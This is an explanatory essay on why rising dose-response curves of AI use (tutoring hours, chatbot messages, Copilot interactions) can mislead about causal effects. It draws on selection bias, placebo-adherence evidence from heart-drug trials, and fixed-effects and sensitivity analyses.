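# Reading dose-response curves as evidence about what an AI intervention does

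## What can make gains rise with AI use?

A dose-response curve plots an outcome measured after treatment against the dose, the amount of treatment people received. Pharmacologists draw these curves for drugs and toxicologists for poisons. Researchers now draw them for AI systems too, with hours, messages or credits as the dose and test scores, finished work or loneliness as the outcome.

Researchers have long treated a rising dose-response curve as evidence of cause and effect. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) notes that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill included the dose-response curve in his criteria for causation in 1965. Hill gave the example that deaths from lung cancer rise steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. He thought this added a great deal to the simpler evidence that smokers die of the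 disease more often than non-smokers.

AI companies sometimes read their own curves this way. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms and matched their answers to usage data. Workers who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits as those who reported saving none. Workers who used the system for about seven kinds of task reported five times the time savings of those who used it for about four. OpenAI concluded that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use". That may be true, but the chart would look the same if extra use did much less for the average worker than it suggests. A worker whose job consists of tasks that AI does well would both use more credits and save more hours, and an enthusiast might use more and also give a higher estimate of the time saved.

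### Potential outcomes and the two curves

A student would end a term with one gain in test score after 5 hours with an AI tutor and another, perhaps larger, gain after 20 hours. Statisticians call these the student's potential outcomes and write them Y(5) and Y(20), or Y(d) for any dose d. The effect of moving this student from 5 hours to 20 is Y(20) − Y(5). Nobody can observe that difference, because the student goes through the term only once, at one dose. Every study of dose therefore needs a substitute for the missing outcome, usually taken from other people.

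Averaging Y(d) over a whole population at each dose gives the causal dose-response curve, which shows the average outcome the same population would have if everyone were set to each dose in turn. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* (2020) builds the curve in this order, starting from each individual's response and then averaging. The observed dose-response curve shows the average outcome among the people who chose each level of use. Its heights at 5 and 20 hours come from different people, so moving along it changes the people as well as the dose.

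Suppose a school has equal numbers of keen and light users of an AI tutor. Without the tutor, keen users would gain 10 points over the term and light users would gain 4. Keen users choose 20 hours of tutoring and light users choose 5, and each hour adds 0.1 point for everyone. Keen users then gain 12 points and light users gain 4.5, so gains rise by 0.5 point per extra hour of use, five times the tutor's actual effect.

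| | Gain at 0 hours | Gain at 5 hours | Gain at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 10 | 10.5 | 12 (observed) |
| Light users | 4 | 4.5 (observed) | 6 |
| Everyone, on average | 7 | 7.5 | 9 |

The bottom row is the causal curve, which rises from 7.5 points at 5 hours to 9 at 20 hours. An analyst with the school's data sees only the two marked cells, 4.5 and 12. These differ by 7.5 points over 15 hours, so the observed slope is 0.5 points per hour, five times the causal slope of 0.1.

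### Splitting the gap between two doses

The error has an exact form. Call the higher dose h and the lower dose l, write D for the dose a person chose, and let E stand for an average. Then add and subtract one quantity that nobody observes, the gain that the heavy users would have had at the low dose:

E[Y | D = h] − E[Y | D = l] = causal part + selection part

causal part = E[Y(h) − Y(l) | D = h]

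selection part = E[Y(l) | D = h] − E[Y(l) | D = l]

The causal part is the effect of the extra dose on the people who took it. In the school, that is 12 − 10.5, or 1.5 points. The selection part is the difference that would remain between heavy and light users if both had taken the low dose. That is 10.5 − 4.5, or 6 points. The two parts add up to the observed difference of 7.5 points, so selection accounts for four-fifths of it. If a head teacher got the light users up to 20 hours, their average gain would rise from 4.5 to 6, not to 12 as the head teacher would expect from the observed slope.

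In this school the whole selection part comes from selection on motivation: people who would have done better anyway choose a higher dose. There is good reason to expect it in real data. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) links a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to official registers, and the workers who took up ChatGPT already earned slightly more before it existed. No chatbot can have caused that gap. *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use* (2026), a survey of Mexican high school students, sorts them by motivation, and the disengaged group reported the least AI use on most writing tasks. Plot writing grades against AI use in such a school and the disengaged would sit at the low end of both. (Drug trials contain a purer case, in which patients who take a placebo faithfully do better than patients who skip it.)

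Motives can also contribute to harmful outcomes. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked 114 adults why they used AI and a year later measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of life. Stronger motives of every type measured, from escape to getting things done, predicted more problematic use. What people used AI for, especially managing their feelings, accounted for much more of the link between motives and problematic use than how often they used it. The sample is small and nobody randomized the motives. Still, a curve of harm against message counts would reflect both how many messages people sent and why they sent them.

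### Other routes to a slope

Motivation is the most familiar reason that a dose-response slope may not match the AI's effect. Four other reasons are common with AI systems, and some of them lower the slope.

**Selection on gains** occurs when people who benefit more from each unit of AI use choose to use more. This requires that the benefit differ between people and that the difference affect how much they use. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) provides evidence that the benefit differs. Anand and Idan randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with a large language model or with traditional resources. Access to the model raised performance on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at eliciting, filtering and checking the model's answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of that skill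 gained little or even lost. If skilled users in an ordinary workplace also use AI more, the observed curve will overstate what more use would do for less skilled users.

It is less clear whether larger gains actually lead people to use AI more. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* found that the gains workers expected from ChatGPT were only weakly related to whether they used it. Employers' restrictions and feeling that they needed training held workers back more, and telling them about the potential time savings hardly changed their behaviour. Economists use the term "essential heterogeneity" when the same unobserved traits drive both whether people participate and how much they gain. *Testing for Essential Heterogeneity in the Marginal Treatment Effects Model* (2026) traces the term to James Heckman and colleagues.

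Selection on gains can mislead even when heavy and light users start out alike. Callaway and colleagues show this for studies that compare changes over time. Such studies usually assume that the outcomes of all dose groups would have moved in parallel without the treatment. This assumption removes the bias from keen users' head start, but not the selection bias that arises when the *low* dose affects the groups differently. The usual check, which looks for parallel movement before the treatment began, cannot detect this remaining bias because nobody had yet taken any dose.

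In their most striking case, everyone uses the AI for the amount of time that helps them most. Suppose a coding assistant helps one engineer most at 5 hours a week, where it adds 1 finished task, and another most at 20 hours, where it adds 4. Beyond those points the benefit falls, so each engineer stops there. The observed curve then rises by 3 tasks over 15 hours, or 0.2 tasks per hour, although another hour would help neither engineer. If a manager took the slope as advice and moved the first engineer up to 20 hours, that engineer would finish fewer tasks.

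**Reverse causation** occurs when the outcome, or an early sign of it, drives the dose, as when people in difficulty look for help. In the school example, suppose the students heading for a 4-point gain took 20 hours of tutoring and the students heading for a 10-point gain took 5. The observed gains would then be 6 and 10.5 points. The slope would be −0.3 point per hour, even though the tutor still adds 0.1 point per hour for everyone. The causal part of the difference would still be 1.5 points, but the selection part would be −6 points, which outweighs it.

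In a study of a university mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional 100 messages to an AI chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam. Less confident students also sent more messages. Among students with the same previous exam score, each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 39% fewer messages. The researchers interpret the exam result mainly as a sign that students let the chatbot do their reasoning for them, and they recommend against chatbots as tutors. An earlier report on the same course, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), warned against interpreting the slope as harm, since struggling students may both seek more help and score lower. That caution seems right. The exam estimate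 controls for previous exam score and initial confidence, but one exam and one short questionnaire can't show which students began to struggle in the following weeks, when the messages were sent and any harm would have occurred.

The same worry applies to companion chatbots, where loneliness and use may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*) reports on more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. People who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. More use also predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a different, single question about isolation.

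**Busy periods.** One person's output can rise with their AI use because some weeks are busier than others. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, studied Microsoft engineers who use the coding assistant Copilot, counting the pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed per week. They point out that a crunch week before a deadline could raise both Copilot use and completed pull requests even if the tool didn't help. An engineer who works twice the usual hours will probably send more prompts and also finish more. Skill and general keenness don't explain this pattern, because it compares different weeks for the same engineer. Weeks spent stuck on a stubborn bug would have the opposite effect and make a useful tool look useless, because the engineer may prompt the assistant all day and finish nothing.

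**Dropout.** People who get nothing from a system tend to leave, while those who stay accumulate hours and months of use. In an Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its model Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The older accounts had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude. The gap fell to about 3 points when comparing users within the same narrow kinds of task, and was about 4 points after adding controls for model, type of use and country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but notes that dropout could also explain the gap, because its data don't include people who signed up a year ago and have since quit.

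Dropout alone can make success appear to rise with use. Suppose half of new users succeed in 70% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 50%, and nobody improves. Newcomers average 60%. If the less successful half quits within six months, the remaining users average 70%, and the chart shows a ten-point gain that looks like learning. Controlling for task or country doesn't fix this, because the people who quit are missing from every category. Dropout can also hide a benefit. A student who masters the material with an AI tutor may stop using it, and a lonely person who makes friends may delete their companion app. The heaviest remaining users would then be the people the system had helped least.

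### What random assignment fixes

All these routes depend on people choosing how much to use AI, either overall or in a given week. If a researcher assigns the dose by lottery, it no longer depends on those choices. With enough students, each group has about the same mix of keen and light users, and of confident and struggling students, so the selection part averages out to zero. Angrist and Pischke make this point in their standard textbook, *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, in a section titled "Random Assignment Solves the Selection Problem".

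Randomization solves the problem only for what is assigned at random, which with AI systems is usually the offer. Suppose the school offers the tutor to a random half of each type of student. Students with the offer gain 8.25 points on average (the mean of 12 and 4.5), and students without it gain 7. The difference of 1.25 points is a true effect of the offer. But among students with the offer, keen users still choose 20 hours and light users still choose 5, so the slope within that group is still 0.5 point per hour. Randomizing the offer does not correct that slope, which is as wrong as before. To get from the offer to an effect per hour, a researcher needs further assumptions, such as those that let the offer serve as an instrument, a random push towards use.

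The Carnegie Mellon course is a real example of the same division. Chen and colleagues randomized 153 students to receive the AI tools earlier or later in the term. While only the early group had access, 59 of its 75 members used the tools at least once, and nobody in the later group did. The early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the following exam, taken without AI, it scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.60 points lower to 0.66 higher, so the data are consistent with a sizeable harm or a slight benefit. Both comparisons are between randomly assigned groups, whereas the 3.02 points per 100 messages come from later in the course, when every student had access and chose how much to use the tools.

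Randomly assigning the dose itself would be more informative. If the school assigned 5 hours to a random half of its students and 20 hours to the other half, and everyone complied, the two halves would gain an average of 7.5 and 9 points, and comparing those averages would recover the true effect of 0.1 point per hour. Full compliance is hard to get, though. A light user assigned 20 hours may stop at 8, and the hours in the data would then partly reflect the student's own choice again.

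## Can motivation alone produce a dose-response curve?

The death rates for doctors in Hill's *The Environment and Disease* show why he valued dose-response curves. Each year lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers, 0.57 per 1,000 of those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more. To explain these figures without blaming tobacco, a critic would need some other feature of life that rises with smoking. Hill thought a feature so closely linked to the number of cigarettes should be easy to detect.

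Motivation may follow the hours a student spends with an AI tutor just as closely, and it is much harder to detect. Hill did not regard a curve as proof of causation. He wrote that none of his nine criteria could settle the matter, and that they help researchers ask "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". Drug trials with a placebo can directly test one other explanation. Patients in the placebo group also decide how many of their pills to take, but the pills contain no drug. If patients who take more still do better, the drug cannot be the reason.

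### The Coronary Drug Project

In the late 1960s, researchers in the Coronary Drug Project randomly assigned men who had survived a heart attack to one of five drugs or a placebo. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which alters the fats in the blood. After five years, 20.0% of the 1,103 men assigned to clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of the 2,789 assigned to placebo, a difference chance could easily explain (Murray and Hernán, 2016, *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*).

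In 1980 the investigators compared men who had taken their capsules with men who had not. At visits every four months, clinic staff had questioned each man or counted his leftover capsules to estimate his adherence, the share of the prescribed dose he had taken. Good adherers took at least 80% over the whole period. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, a commentary by Curt Furberg, gives the share of each group that died within five years:

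| | Good adherers | Poor adherers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 9.6 points |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 13.1 points |

The second row rules out reading the first as evidence that clofibrate saves the lives of those who take it. A dummy capsule can hardly prevent a fatal heart attack, so the causal part of the placebo gap is zero and selection accounts for all 13.1 points. When the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial, the placebo gap fell only to 9.4 points. The men were already an unusually reliable group, because a man could enter the trial only if he took at least 80% of his placebo during a two-month trial run (Murray and Hernán, 2018, *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*).

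Other trials show the same pattern. The James Lind Library commentary reports a trial of aspirin after heart attacks in which 6.1% of good adherers on aspirin and 5.1% of those on placebo died, compared with 21.9% and 22.0% of poor adherers. A meta-analysis that Furberg cites found that good adherers had a little over half the odds of dying that poor adherers had, whether they took the drug or a placebo. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a trial in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo had twice the rate of hip fractures and 1.67 times the rate of cancer deaths. It also mentions a study that linked good adherence to fewer car and workplace accidents. The pattern is common but not universal. Furberg notes that it did not appear among the Coronary Drug Project's patients on high-dose oestrogen.

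### Motivation or failing health

The placebo gap could come from illness rather than from motivation in the everyday sense. A man whose heart is failing may stop taking his capsules because he feels ill, and then die of heart failure. This would be reverse causation, and data on patients' health during the trial can show how much of the gap it explains.

Murray and Hernán reanalyzed the placebo group's data to find out. The official data tapes had become unreadable, but the project's main statistician, Paul Canner, had kept a copy. When they repeated the 1980 analysis on this copy, they found an unadjusted gap of 14.3 points, close to the original 13.1. They then changed the analysis in stages.

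Murray and Hernán first changed how missed visits were handled. The 1980 investigators had counted a man who missed a visit as taking no capsules. But men who had just missed a visit were dying at 1.8 times the rate of the others, so this rule moved dying men into the poor-adherer group. Murray and Hernán assumed instead that a man's adherence stayed as it was at his last visit, and they dropped men who missed more than three visits in a row. The gap fell to 11.0 points. Adjusting for characteristics at the start of the trial reduced it to 7.0, and adjusting for later events such as new angina or heart failure reduced it to 2.5 (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0).

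The last adjustment was impossible in 1980 because it uses inverse probability weighting, which nobody had developed yet. This method gives extra weight to people whose adherence is unusual for someone in their state of health. Suppose 100 men develop heart failure and 100 stay well. Fifty of the sick men and 90 of the well men keep taking their capsules. Whether or not they keep taking the capsules, 40% of the sick men and 10% of the well men die. Overall, 21% of the men who continue die, compared with 35% of those who stop, because a larger share of those who stop are sick.

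If we count every sick man twice, every well man who continued 1.11 times and every well man who stopped ten times, the men who continued represent 100 sick and 100 well men, and so do the men who stopped. The death rate is then 25% in both groups.

Roughly 3 of the 14.3 points came from how missed visits were handled, 4 from differences at the start, and 4.5 from events during the trial. Failing health seems to explain much of what looked like a difference in character. But the adjustments don't fully separate health from character, because they also covered smoking and each man's earlier adherence, which probably reflect both.

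In their 2018 paper, Murray and Hernán used methods that account for when each man died. The adjusted gap ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points across models, which again suggests that most of the original gap had gone. But the intervals were very wide, and the one around the highest estimate (−6.3 to 15.3 points) still included the original gap. Murray and Hernán also point out that a placebo group can test an adjustment only if the placebo does not affect the outcome. That assumption is safe for death but doubtful for pain. Loneliness and self-reported time savings, two common outcomes in AI studies, are more like pain in this respect.

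Researchers can use this test before they estimate the effect of a drug. If good and poor adherers to placebo die at the same rate after adjustment, there is more reason to trust the same adjustment in the drug group. Murray, Claggett and colleagues (2020) ran the test on a trial of the heart drug candesartan in *Adherence-adjustment in placebo-controlled randomized trials*. They estimated that, after adjustment, good adherence to placebo multiplied the death rate by 0.91, close to the value of 1 that would mean no difference. However, the interval around that estimate ran from 0.51 to 2.52, so the test could easily have missed a serious bias.

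All of these adjustments relied on records of each patient's health at regular visits over years. Few studies of AI use have anything similar.

### Subtracting the placebo curve

In 1991, Bradley Efron and David Feldman instead used the placebo group to measure selection, whatever its causes, and then subtracted it. Their data covered 164 men assigned to cholestyramine, a drug for lowering cholesterol, and 171 assigned to placebo in the same trial. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the measurements. Every man had the same nominal dose for the same period, on average 7.3 years, and the dose variable was the proportion he actually took. The outcome was the change in his cholesterol from before the trial to the average reading during it. The "before" figure was a weighted average of two readings, with a weight of one-quarter on the reading from before the men received advice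 on diet and three-quarters on the reading from after it.

In the drug group, cholesterol fell further the more of the drug a man took. The placebo group showed the same pattern, but with a flatter curve. Bartolucci and Grilli (2010), in *Likelihood inference for a semi-parametric causal model addressing partial compliance*, fitted a line to the placebo data and found that men who took all of their placebo lowered their cholesterol by about 11 milligrams per decilitre more than men who took none. Zhang (2019), in *Causal Inference in Dose-Response with Compliance and Its Extensions in Genetic Studies*, suggests that family support or education might lead a man both to take his pills and to lower his cholesterol in other ways.

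Write z for the proportion of the dose that a man takes, T(z) for the average improvement at z in the drug group and C(z) for the average improvement at z in the placebo group. If men who take the proportion z are the same kind of men in both groups, then

T(z) − C(z) = E[Y(z) − Y(0) | a man would take z]

The right-hand side is the causal part of the difference between dose z and no drug. The placebo group shows how the men who took dose z would have done without the drug. Taking pills may itself have a psychological effect, but this cancels out if it is the same in both groups.

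To see how the subtraction works, suppose the school with the AI tutor could give half its students a dummy tutor that looks like the real one and is just as appealing but teaches nothing.

| | Hours chosen | Gain with real tutor | Gain with dummy tutor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 20 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Light users | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

Among students with the real tutor, gains rise by 0.5 point per hour. The differences in the last column rise by 1.5 points over 15 hours, or 0.1 point per hour, which is the tutor's true effect.

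The subtraction gave the right slope here only because an hour of tutoring helps keen and light users equally. Suppose an hour adds 0.2 point for keen users and still adds 0.1 for light users. Keen users then gain 14 points with the real tutor, and the subtraction gives effects of 4 points for keen users and 0.5 for light users. Both are correct for the students who chose those hours. But the line between them rises by 0.23 point per hour, more than an hour adds for either group, because the subtraction removes selection on motivation but not selection on gains. The causal curve for the whole school rises by 0.15 point per hour.

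Zhang describes how Efron and Feldman also had to assume that the effect of a given dose does not depend on how well a person would have done without it. If it does, the researcher has to specify in advance what form the dependence takes. A trial in which each man chooses his own dose cannot show which form is right, because nobody sees how a man who took the full dose would have responded to half of it.

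### Side effects and matching by rank

Another problem for Efron and Feldman was that men took less of the drug than of the placebo. According to *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects on sample size*, side effects reduced compliance in the full trial to 50.8% on the drug, compared with 67.3% on placebo. A man who took 60% of his cholestyramine was therefore probably more conscientious than a man who took 60% of his placebo, so comparing the two would be unfair.

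They dealt with this by matching men by rank. They compared the man at the 30th percentile of compliance in the drug group with the man at the 30th percentile in the placebo group, even if the two had taken different proportions of their doses. This works if side effects lower everyone's compliance without changing the order. Suppose the real tutor in the school is tiring, so keen users stop at 12 hours and light users at 3. Keen users are still the heaviest users, so matching by rank gives differences of 1.2 points at 12 hours and 0.3 at 3 hours, and the slope is again 0.1.

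If side effects change how students rank by hours of use, matching by rank can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose keen students find the real tutor patronizing and use it for 5 hours, while light users enjoy it and use it for 20. Keen students then gain 10.5 points and light users gain 6. With the dummy tutor, keen students choose 20 hours and gain 10 points, while light users choose 5 hours and gain 4. Matching by rank compares the light users' 6 points with the keen students' 10, and the keen students' 10.5 with the light users' 4. The analyst would conclude that 20 hours of tutoring lowers gains by 4 points and that 5 hours raises them by 6.5, when the true effects are +2 and +0.5. The average difference between the real-tutor and dummy-tutor groups would still be correct at 1.25 points, because it doesn't depend on matching students.

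Something milder probably happened in the cholestyramine trial. The drug causes gas, which may trouble a careful patient as much as a careless one. If so, the men who took little of the drug would include both careless men and careful men who felt unwell, while the men who took little placebo were mostly careless. Bartolucci and Grilli estimated a correlation of 0.69 between the proportion of the drug a man would take and the proportion of the placebo he would take. This is well short of the perfect agreement in rank that Efron and Feldman assumed. They caution that the data contain little information about this correlation, since no man was in both groups. Jin and Rubin (2008), in *Principal stratification for causal inference with extended partial compliance*, reanalysed the trial without assuming that the men would rank in the same order on the drug as on the placebo.

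Wanis, Madenci and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for adherence in randomized trials*, applied the weighting method to this trial's placebo group, with adherence as a continuous dose from 0% to 100%. The outcome was coronary heart disease within seven years. Before adjustment, the estimated risk at full adherence was 6.1 to 7.7 percentage points lower than at zero adherence, depending on the model. After adjustment, it was between 1.8 points lower and 2.2 points higher. As in the Coronary Drug Project, most of the placebo's apparent effect disappeared. But the adjusted estimate still varied by 4 points depending on the model, which could hide a modest effect or create the appearance of one. Hours and messages are also continuous doses, so analysts of AI use face the same choice of models, usually without a placebo group to check it against.

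### When a gradient still helps

A placebo group can have a dose-response curve, so a curve does not prove an effect. It may still make an effect harder to explain away, and Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, worked out how much harder. He imagined matching each treated person with untreated people who have the same recorded traits, and asked how strongly a hidden trait would have to influence who gets the treatment to account for the whole result. He expressed the answer as a ratio of odds, where 3 means that one of two matched people may have three times the other's odds of treatment. A finding that requires a higher ratio is harder to explain away. The ratio is about 6 for heavy smoking and lung cancer, but only 1.3 for a study of coffee and heart attacks.

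In one of Rosenbaum's examples, a unit of treatment raises the outcome by half a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely outcomes are spread. If every treated person receives one unit, the ratio is 2.58. If the doses are instead half a unit, one unit and one and a half units, the average dose is the same but the data contain a gradient, and the ratio rises to 2.97. The gradient helps somewhat, but giving everyone one and a half units helps more, raising the ratio to 4.06 even though the data then contain no gradient. When a unit of treatment raises the outcome by only a tenth of an SD, the three ratios are 1.21, 1.25 and 1.33, so a gradient adds almost nothing. Rosenbaum advises comparing widely separated doses where possible and using whatever variation in dose the data already contain.

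His advice is harder to apply when people choose their own dose. The calculations cap the influence of hidden traits at the same level for every dose. But someone who spends 20 hours with an AI tutor probably differs more from a non-user than someone who spends 5 hours does, so comparing more extreme doses may increase the hidden bias along with the effect.

### The missing placebo in AI trials

To copy Efron and Feldman's method, an AI researcher would need a control group with its own curve. In most AI trials the control group goes without the system, so everyone in it has a dose of zero and C(z) is a single point. At Carnegie Mellon, for example, the researchers know the later group's average score while it waited for access, but not which of its members would have sent hundreds of messages.

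A good dummy would be hard to build. A placebo capsule looks like the real thing for years, but students would notice in the first session that a dummy tutor was teaching them nothing. Keen students might well be the first to abandon it, which would change the order of use just as severe side effects can. A weakened version of the real system would hold people's attention for longer, but it would probably also teach them something, so the subtraction would give only the effect of the stronger version over the weaker one. In one trial of a companion chatbot, the control group played word games, and researchers could in principle measure how much each person played. But someone who plays word games for an hour a day would not necessarily talk to a chatbot for an hour a day.

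## Does comparing each person with themselves remove the selection?

Without a dummy system, AI researchers can instead deal with the differences between keen and light users by comparing records of the same people over time. An engineer who is skilled in March is still skilled in April, so if that engineer finishes more work in weeks of heavy AI use than in weeks without it, skill can't be the reason.

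Heilman and colleagues made this comparison for GitHub Copilot. They followed 16,223 software engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organization for 43 weeks in 2025, which gave them 413,732 engineer-weeks (one engineer's record for one week). They ruled out an experiment because Copilot was already in wide use. Taking it away from some engineers would have disrupted their work, driven them to other assistants, and measured the effect of losing a tool rather than the benefit of having one.

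### Each engineer's own baseline

Their main tool is the fixed effect, a separate baseline that the model estimates for each engineer. Suppose Ana finishes 5 pull requests in a week without Copilot and 6 in a week of heavy use, while Ben finishes 2 and 2.4, so Copilot adds 20% for both. Over four weeks, Ana uses it heavily in three and Ben in one. The heavy-use weeks then average 5.1 pull requests and the others 2.75, a difference of 85%, mostly because Ana, the faster engineer, supplies three of the four heavy-use weeks. With fixed effects, the model compares each engineer's heavy-use weeks only with that engineer's other weeks, and it estimates 20%.

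Each calendar week gets a baseline too, which removes holidays, reorganizations and anything else that moves everyone's output together. The full model is

ln E[pull requests] = engineer baseline + week baseline + β₁ × coding hours + β₂ × browser hours + β₃ × Low + β₄ × Moderate + β₅ × High

Low, Moderate and High equal 1 in weeks with that level of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The dose is the number of interactions, which includes suggestions, prompts and accepted suggestions. Because the left side is a logarithm, each coefficient can be converted to a percentage change. The coefficient for high use is 0.340, and e^0.340 is 1.405, which corresponds to 40.5% more pull requests than in a zero-use week with the same hours.

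| Copilot use | Interactions in the week | Share of engineer-weeks | Pull requests, compared with zero use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 32.5% | |
| Low | 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| Moderate | 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| High | 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

Chance matters little with this much data, since the 95% confidence interval for high use runs from roughly 37% to 44%. The doubt is that the baselines don't remove whatever changes from week to week for one engineer, most obviously the kind of work. An engineer might spend one week on routine changes to well-documented code, which Copilot handles well and which are quick to finish anyway, and the next week hunting a single memory leak.

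This problem arises in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026), a study of 5,346 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. In the month when a developer first used Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code by itself, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The agent may have helped developers work in languages they didn't know, or they may have installed it because they had already decided to write an app in an unfamiliar language. When Quispe and Xu left out all the code changes that the agent had co-written, about two-thirds of the rise remained, so the rise wasn't just the agent's own output. But we would also expect this result if developers chose the new project first and then installed the agent. Quispe and Xu call their estimates associations.

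### Seven tests

To read their curve as an effect, Heilman and colleagues have to assume that nothing else moves Copilot use and pull requests together once the model accounts for the engineer, the week and the hours. No data can confirm this assumption, but they ran seven falsification tests, which looked for patterns that particular rival explanations would produce.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
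|---|---|---|
| Engineers use every AI tool more in weeks when they are engaged | Replace Copilot use with use of the AI features in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Teams and Outlook | Almost flat, about +3% at high use |
| A team deadline raises both use and output | Replace the engineer's pull requests with those of teammates | +1% to +2% |
| Engineers write more code by reviewing less | Replace pull requests with reviews of teammates' code | Reviews also rise with use |
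| Good spells last for several weeks | Add the previous and the following week's use | Previous week near zero, following week slightly negative |
| Engineers split the same work into smaller pieces | Separate pull requests by number of files | Steepest for seven or more files: +11%, +47%, +70% |
| Heavy-use weeks contain easier work | Remove pull requests that touch only configuration or documentation files | Steeper at moderate and high use: +21%, +51%, +58% |
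| The result depends on how use is measured | Count days of use instead of interactions | +54% at four or more days |

The tests with Office software and with teammates' output are the most persuasive. General enthusiasm for AI or a shared deadline should have shown up in them, and hardly anything did. But neither test can detect something specific to one engineer's coding in one week.

Some of the other results could reflect either an effect of Copilot or busy weeks. Heilman and colleagues open by asking whether heavy-use weeks are just busy weeks in which more of everything gets done. In the reviewing test, engineers wrote more pull requests and also reviewed more of other people's. Copilot may have freed time for reviewing, but a busy week would produce the same pattern. The result for large pull requests is ambiguous too. Heilman and colleagues mention that landing a big feature could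 raise both Copilot use and output, and it would probably raise the count of large pull requests most. They also acknowledge that days of use mainly tracks days spent coding, so it is a weak check on a result that busy weeks might explain.

They concede that the result could still reflect tasks that were easier in ways file counts don't capture, or bursts of motivation that don't show up in coding time. A pull request opened in one week may also contain work from earlier weeks. They write that only a randomized experiment could settle the question definitively.

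### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A sensitivity analysis puts numbers on this kind of doubt. Suppose some weeks bring easy work, and that in those weeks an engineer finishes R times as many pull requests in the same hours, with or without Copilot. Write p for the share of weeks that are easy. If Copilot did nothing at all, high-use weeks would still beat zero-use weeks by the ratio

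[1 + (R − 1) × p in high-use weeks] ÷ [1 + (R − 1) × p in zero-use weeks]

Dividing the observed ratio of 1.405 by this one gives what is left for Copilot.

| R | Easy weeks among high-use weeks | Easy weeks among zero-use weeks | Ratio from easy work alone | Left for Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 69% | 20% | 1.12 | +26% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 20% | 1.22 | +15% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 1.15 | +22% |
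| 2 | 69% | 20% | 1.41 | 0% |

R has to be at least 1.405 to explain the whole result, however unevenly the easy weeks are distributed. A doubling is plausible when the alternative is a week spent on one stubborn bug. It is less plausible that easy work is more than three times as common in high-use weeks as in zero-use weeks, though nobody has measured this. The milder hidden causes in the first three rows would remove between about a third and two-thirds of the estimate.

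The same arithmetic weakens Heilman and colleagues' argument that a curve that rises and then flattens fits a real effect better than it fits confounding. If easy weeks make up 20% of zero-use weeks, 45% of low-use weeks, 67% of moderate-use weeks and 69% of high-use weeks, and R is 2, then easy work alone produces increases of 21%, 39% and 41% over zero-use weeks. These increases match the published curve, including its flattening, even though the calculation assumes Copilot has no effect.

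### Holding coding time constant

The model compares weeks with equal coding and browser time, so that longer hours aren't mistaken for higher productivity. This changes the estimand, the quantity the study estimates, to Copilot's effect on pull requests at a given level of effort. The estimate therefore excludes any effect Copilot has by changing how many hours people code.

Heilman and colleagues argue that this makes their figure a lower bound on the total effect, since Copilot may also free up hours, but only if engineers don't systematically shift the time they save to other kinds of work. Taken at face value, their coefficients imply that each coding hour adds 0.021 on the log scale. If heavy use leads an engineer to code five hours more, the total effect is 0.340 + 0.105 = 0.445, or 56% more pull requests, and the published 41% is too low. If the engineer finishes sooner and codes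 five hours less, the total is 0.340 − 0.105 = 0.235, or 26%, and 41% is too high.

Holding hours constant can also bias the efficiency estimate, even if a coin toss decided who used Copilot each week. Suppose Copilot saves ten hours a week and doesn't change how many pull requests get finished.

| | Coding hours without Copilot | Coding hours with Copilot | Pull requests either way |
|---|---|---|---|
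| Easy week | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Hard week | 30 | 20 | 2 |

An analyst who compares weeks with 20 coding hours is comparing hard weeks with Copilot to easy weeks without it. Copilot then appears to halve output, even though it saved everyone ten hours. If it had instead added ten hours of checking, a comparison at 30 hours would show it doubling output. This bias arises because coding time depends on both Copilot and the difficulty of the work, and difficulty also affects output. Dropping coding time from the model would remove this bias but bring back the bias from busy weeks. Reporting estimates with and without coding time would at least show how much the result depends on that choice.

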